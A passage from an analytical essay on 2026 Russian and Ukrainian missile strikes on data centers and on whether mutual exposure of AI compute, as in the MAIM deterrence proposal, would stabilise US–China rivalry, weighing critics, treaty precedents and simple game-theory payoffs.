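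Russia kept striking data centers after the retaliation against Yandex. On October 19, eleven days after the first strike on Yandex, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at a Datagroup data center beyond repair, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). On December 2, Russia's Defense Ministry said it had hit another data center, in Dnipro, which it said helped Ukrainian forces process intelligence and satellite images. Lenta.ru's *Удары России по Украине 2 декабря* (2026) lists warehouses, a gas hub, a locomotive and a cargo ship among the other targets that night.

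It is harder to tell whether Russia held back at all. Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) counts five such strikes in October, which looks slower than eight companies in about two weeks. The two counts are hard to compare, though, because several companies can share a building, the periods overlap, and Sputnik counted only the strikes that the Defense Ministry chose to announce. Any slowdown could also mean that Russia started with the easiest targets.

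Ukraine's attacks did hurt Russia. In November about 90 percent of Russia's available cloud capacity was in use and companies were looking for space abroad, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026), which cites Kommersant. Moscow may not have expected this. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine* (2026) reports that Putin admitted the authorities had not foreseen Ukraine's earlier attacks on the warehouses of two online retailers. If they hadn't foreseen the attacks on Yandex either, they could hardly have taken the damage into account beforehand, but they did not stop after suffering it.

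The two governments also disagreed about who was retaliating. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the attacks on Yandex as a new phase in a months-long Ukrainian campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses need. Meduza's *Kremlin on Ukrainian strikes on Ozon warehouses* (2026) reports that in August the Kremlin's spokesman promised more strikes on Ukraine in response to that campaign. On October 15 Putin said of the Ukrainians, "They started it. They shouldn't have started it" (The Moscow Times, *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers*, 2026). The Ukrainian news agency УНН reports that he called Russia's attacks on energy sites and data centers a response to strikes on refineries.

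By Kyiv's account, Russia attacked data centers and Ukraine retaliated in kind. Putin says Ukraine had already attacked refineries, and that Russia retaliated by striking a different type of target. Equal retaliation can end a conflict only if both sides agree on when it began.

Data centers can also be close to civilians. Two strikes on a Kyiv data center on September 27 injured three people, two of them children, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026). A victim that loses a data center in the middle of a city may not consider striking a remote one an equal response.

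The attacks on data centers widened the war to a new kind of target on both sides, but they added little to a conflict in which each country was already launching thousands of drones a month. Nobody knows how many more data centers Russia would have hit if Ukraine had not retaliated. The exchange also doesn't show whether a threat to retaliate can prevent the first strike.

Russia and Ukraine were already at war. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russia did not have to worry about a nuclear reply from it. If the United States or China lost a data center campus to an attack in peacetime, its leaders would know that firing even one missile in return could turn a single raid into a war between nuclear powers.

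## Does mutual exposure of data centers make the rivalry stable?

The danger that a single raid could grow into a nuclear war might itself keep the peace. If each side can destroy the other's data centers but not its missiles, neither can make itself safe by attacking first, so leaving the data centers exposed may do no harm. This argument has five premises:

1. Each side can wreck the other's AI compute.
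2. Wrecking it disarms neither side.
3. The victim would retaliate with the forces it has left, and the retaliation would hurt.
4. Neither side wants to stop the other's AI project badly enough to accept that retaliation.
5. Both sides know all of this.

If all five are true, neither government should want to bomb the other's data centers, even in a crisis. But critics can dispute each one, and some are hard to combine.

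### Wrecking compute without disarming anyone

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the MAIM proposal in the month it appeared. One of their objections was that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats this objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

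Hackers might do only partial damage too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved version.

Later that year, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They point to lax security at most AI companies, huge data centers that are hard to bury, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. An attacker also doesn't need to hit hundreds of targets to delay one company's next model, since two sites held more than half of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. The first premise is therefore plausible if "wreck" means delaying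 a particular project. Stopping a whole country's AI development would take many more attacks, probably repeated ones, and China would find it harder than the United States to carry them out with conventional missiles.

The second premise has better evidence. No public source shows that nuclear forces need AI data centers to launch weapons, and a strike on the largest sites today would probably remove only a few percent of a major power's capacity for cyber retaliation. This could change if an army moved its targeting into a few secure buildings or planned to attack with hundreds of thousands of AI agents. Its rival might not notice the change.

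Governments can prevent this by copying their military models and spreading out the chips that run them. But copies and spare chips also help a damaged AI project restart, so a country that makes the second premise more secure may weaken the first. The two premises are most compatible if training stays concentrated while military inference is spread out, which is possible because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

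### Retaliation, and the reasons to risk it

A government that openly bombed a nuclear power's data centers would have to take the danger of retaliation seriously, even if it thought a nuclear response unlikely. Covert sabotage carries less of this risk because the victim may not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. Nuclear missiles that can survive an attack therefore protect data centers much better against bombing than against tampering.

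That matches what a MIRI essay reports from tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both countries kept developing AI, but more slowly. The essay's author had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development, but cautioned that the sample was small. If real governments behaved this way, the third premise could hold for bombing while the two countries steadily sabotaged each other in secret.

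The fourth premise is the weakest, because MAIM requires it to be false in some cases. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack a project that threatens their survival. They also think officials who believed a rival was about to win might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of their own AI. Leaders that desperate might also accept considerable retaliation.

RAND's research on preventive attack, which Clark quotes, adds that leaders' belief in powerful AI is most dangerous if they also think the first country to get it will keep its lead. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which players acted on a similar fear. Those who saw their governments falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying its AI.

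Mazarr thinks leaders will have less reason to fear sudden defeat than MAIM assumes. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientific discoveries will still need testing, and factories will still have to build any new weapons. He also reports that neither government now seems to expect a sudden defeat.

The Zero Energy hacking tests support both sides of this dispute, since the models improved very quickly but in only one skill. Mazarr concedes that leaders' perceptions will matter at least as much as the facts, so the fourth premise may be true in 2026 and become false after one alarming intelligence report.

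### What each side can see

Even a government that would attack only a truly dangerous project must be able to recognize one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

Arnold describes four problems with monitoring a rival's AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm might matter more, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. A breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to react. Spies would also have to watch many laboratories at many sites. Finally, spying can provoke a rival, especially since the same spies could steal the technology.

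A government may miss a real threat because it sees too little, or attack a harmless project because it misreads what it sees. Even if each of two governments had only an independent 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake each year, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent.

Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack once it gets close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. This resembles Schelling's burglar, except that shooting the burglar stops him from shooting back, whereas bombing a rival's data centers leaves it with the missiles to bomb yours. As long as *d*, the disarming share, stays close to zero, fear of losing your own data centers is a poor reason to strike first, but fear of what the rival is about to build is still a reason.

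Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, and they propose ways to improve visibility. But a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects may attack because it wrongly judges a project to be dangerous.

### Two goals that conflict

"Stability" can mean that nobody attacks data centers, or that nobody makes a reckless bid for AI dominance. Fear of retaliation makes attacks less likely but reckless bids more likely.

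| What a rival fears more | Exposed data centers | A bid for AI dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Fairly safe from open attack | Probably goes ahead |
| The AI project | Likely targets | Rivals try to stop it |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest weakness in the threat. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case the United States could deter them from attacking its AI projects.

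Both goals could still be met if rivals feared retaliation more than they feared ordinary data centers, but less than they feared a bid for superintelligence. They would then leave ordinary sites alone and attack only those used in such a bid. Each side would have to know which sites were which, and all of Arnold's objections apply to that requirement.

### What the ABM Treaty protected

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 in support of exposure. The treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend only its capital and one field of missile silos against missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. Two years later they cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota.

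The treaty left nearly all cities exposed but allowed each side to protect some of the weapons it would use to retaliate. The treaty is a precedent for leaving data centers exposed only if they are more like cities than like missile silos.

| | City | Missile silo | Large training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would losing it weaken retaliation? | Hardly | Yes | Hardly, at present |
| Would an attacker gain by destroying it? | Very little | Yes, because fewer missiles could hit back | Yes, because the rival's next model would be late |
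| Would many people die? | Yes, possibly millions | Few at the site, but fallout could kill many | Few, if the site is remote |

A training cluster resembles a city in the first row but a silo in the second. Cities made good hostages because nobody had much to gain by destroying them. Destroying Leningrad would not have made Americans any safer from Soviet missiles. A government that fears its rival's next model has something to gain by destroying the cluster training it, and the attack is easier to consider because it would kill few people.

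The treaty also left cities open to a second strike, which each superpower was supposed to launch only if it had been attacked. MAIM leaves data centers open to a first strike. Mazarr writes that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which depended on neither side being able to escape retaliation if it struck first.

Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD a teaching device and say that their argument depends on the features of AI. If so, the ABM Treaty is weak evidence that mutual exposure of data centers would make the rivalry stable. It shows that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable, but the agreement lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted to build more missile defenses.

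### Ladders, locations and inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect mutual exposure to be safe without further rules. They want both sides to know the escalation ladder in advance. They also want states to develop more ways to sabotage AI projects by hacking, so they don't have to use missiles.

A published escalation ladder would help a victim understand what an attacker had done, though not where the attacker would stop. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal growing discomfort through escalating sabotage, but the covert steps are poor signals, as is secret retaliation.

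Another rule would put large data centers in remote places, much as the superpowers put missile silos far from big cities. This would save lives in an attack but might also make an attack more tempting. Under the decision rule used earlier, a striker that expected 40 units of retaliation would attack only if it feared a loss of more than 150. If it expected only 30 because fewer people would die, that threshold would fall to about 117. Remote siting is probably still worth it, since a strike that kills thousands is much more likely to lead to a larger war.

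The model for inspections is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show they were not hiding missile deployments. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors could examine a data center's code and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing any secrets. They also mention joint off-switches. Arnold objects that the AI inspectors don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

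Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because without inspections a government can't see inside its rival's data centers and doesn't know when to carry out the threat. It might have to threaten something it can see, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and the rival would probably treat this as blackmail. Espionage could supply the missing information if it worked well enough.

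### Whether the threat would deter a bid for dominance

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work:

- a clear red line
- attacks that the victim can see coming
- certainty about who attacked
- retaliatory forces that survive
- retaliation that reliably succeeds
- weapons that are hard to lose control of
- a shared understanding of all this

They think AI lacks four of the conditions (the red line, the visibility, the certainty about who attacked and the shared understanding) and that the other three are doubtful. Their doubt about whether retaliatory forces would survive concerns future AI attacks. Those forces would mostly survive a strike on data centers with today's weapons.

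They add that governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data center as outrageous. Both attitudes would have to change for MAIM to work.

MIRI reaches a similar verdict from general conditions for deterrence. It says a red line must block the path to what the threat is meant to prevent, and rivals must be able to monitor it and explain it to each other. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. MIRI thinks that is far too late, because little time might remain before the AI became decisive. Companies also hand over research to AI gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place.

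The threat may also be too weak. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman and colleagues that a country loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well keep going. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a government, and its rivals have a 60 percent chance of stopping the project. Trying is still worth 40, so the government would give up only if the project cost more than that or its rivals threatened further harm. MIRI expects that rivals would have to threaten broader punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

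Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation", they write, because rivals would disrupt a threatening project before it could hurt them. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The comparison may worry readers more than it reassures them, because the strikes of June 2025 did not prevent another war within a year.

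The defense of vague red lines is stronger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. But a country has to decide to black out its rival, whereas AI companies could cross a vague line without anyone deciding to, because they move toward automated research in the course of ordinary work.

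Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that threats can be useful even if they fail to stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. In their view, rivals will be tempted to attack one another whatever anyone recommends, and MAIM at least offers some rules. The critics have not shown that a race without such rules would be safer, but some have proposed different rules.

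### Making compute survive instead

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence about AI and avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants it to become resilient, partly by hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening its AI infrastructure. He calls the result Resilient Equilibrium, and wants any attacker to expect retaliation by many means.

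*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. The strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare the armed forces to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Its aim is to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

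Neither proposal needs to protect the retaliatory forces from a strike on data centers, because nearly all of those forces would survive one. Resilience can reduce the attacker's reward, though. Under the decision rule, halving the chance that a strike works doubles the loss an attacker must fear before striking is worthwhile.

A rival may attack before the work is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their models. If its rivals' data centers remain exposed, such a country has a reason to wait, because it can still disrupt them later.

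Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival's project is dangerous, and will learn in a year whether it is. The government would lose 400 if the project is dangerous and nothing otherwise. As before, a successful strike averts half the loss, and any strike reduces the government's payoff by 45. Striking now is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 200 − 45 = 15. Waiting and striking only if the project proves dangerous is worth 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.5 × 400 − 45) = 37.5, provided the project stays exposed.

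| Chance that a strike would work next year | Value of striking now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, if the owner does nothing | 15 | 37.5 | Wait |
| 0.4, if the owner disperses some compute | 15 | 17.5 | Wait |
| 0.2, if the owner moves the project deep underground | 15 | 0 | Strike now |

In the last row, the government strikes a project that may be harmless because it will soon lose the chance to strike. If the owner had finished the underground site before the government started to worry, striking would have been worth −25, and the government would not have attacked. So hardening can alarm a rival during construction and calm it once complete. The construction period is a particular problem for underground data centers because they take much longer to build than ordinary ones.

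The example supports taking small, early steps. Keeping spare capacity, backing up data and spreading military inference over many sites would protect services that a rival has little reason to fear. A vast underground cluster for training the most advanced models is much more likely to look like a bid for dominance. The smaller steps avoid part of the objection to hardening, but they leave the most valuable clusters exposed, as MAIM recommends.

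Concealment is the weakest part of Mazarr's plan. He wants the United States to reassure China by being open about its intentions, but also to hide parts of its AI infrastructure. A Chinese analyst who discovered a hidden data center might reasonably doubt the reassurances. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative to MAIM, in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation, harden its sites and keep China from learning how far American AI had advanced. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

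### What talks could add

The choice between sabotage and restraint resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the AI race this way. In the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the United States and China both choose sabotage if they play only once.

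To see why, suppose each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country therefore gets 1 more by sabotaging, whatever the other does. In the textbook version, repeated play can solve this problem because each side can punish betrayal later. With these numbers, cooperation can last if both value the next round at least half as much as the current one. But RAND found that repeated play, like the prospect of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes, made its version of the game less stable. One possible reason is that a country that expects a breakthrough to settle the contest has little reason to fear later punishment.

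Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude the opposite, that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. The results of such models depend heavily on the assumed payoffs. If racing is dangerous enough to the country that does it, for instance because it might lose control of its own AI, restraint can be the better choice even when the rival keeps racing.

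The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. In May 2026 their leaders told officials to set up a channel for further discussions, according to CNAS (2026). In September they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two sides, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

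Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that these agreements do not limit anyone's AI or change the balance of power, and that nobody can verify or enforce them. She considers them confidence-building measures, which reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation, rather than arms control. They could still help with the fifth premise. If a training cluster failed during a crisis, its owner could use the channel to ask the other government whether it had caused the failure. A guilty government might lie, but an innocent one could quickly deny involvement and offer evidence.

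A rival can misread even an honest message. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A hotline would have let the Americans explain what they meant, but the Chinese would still have had to decide whether to believe them.
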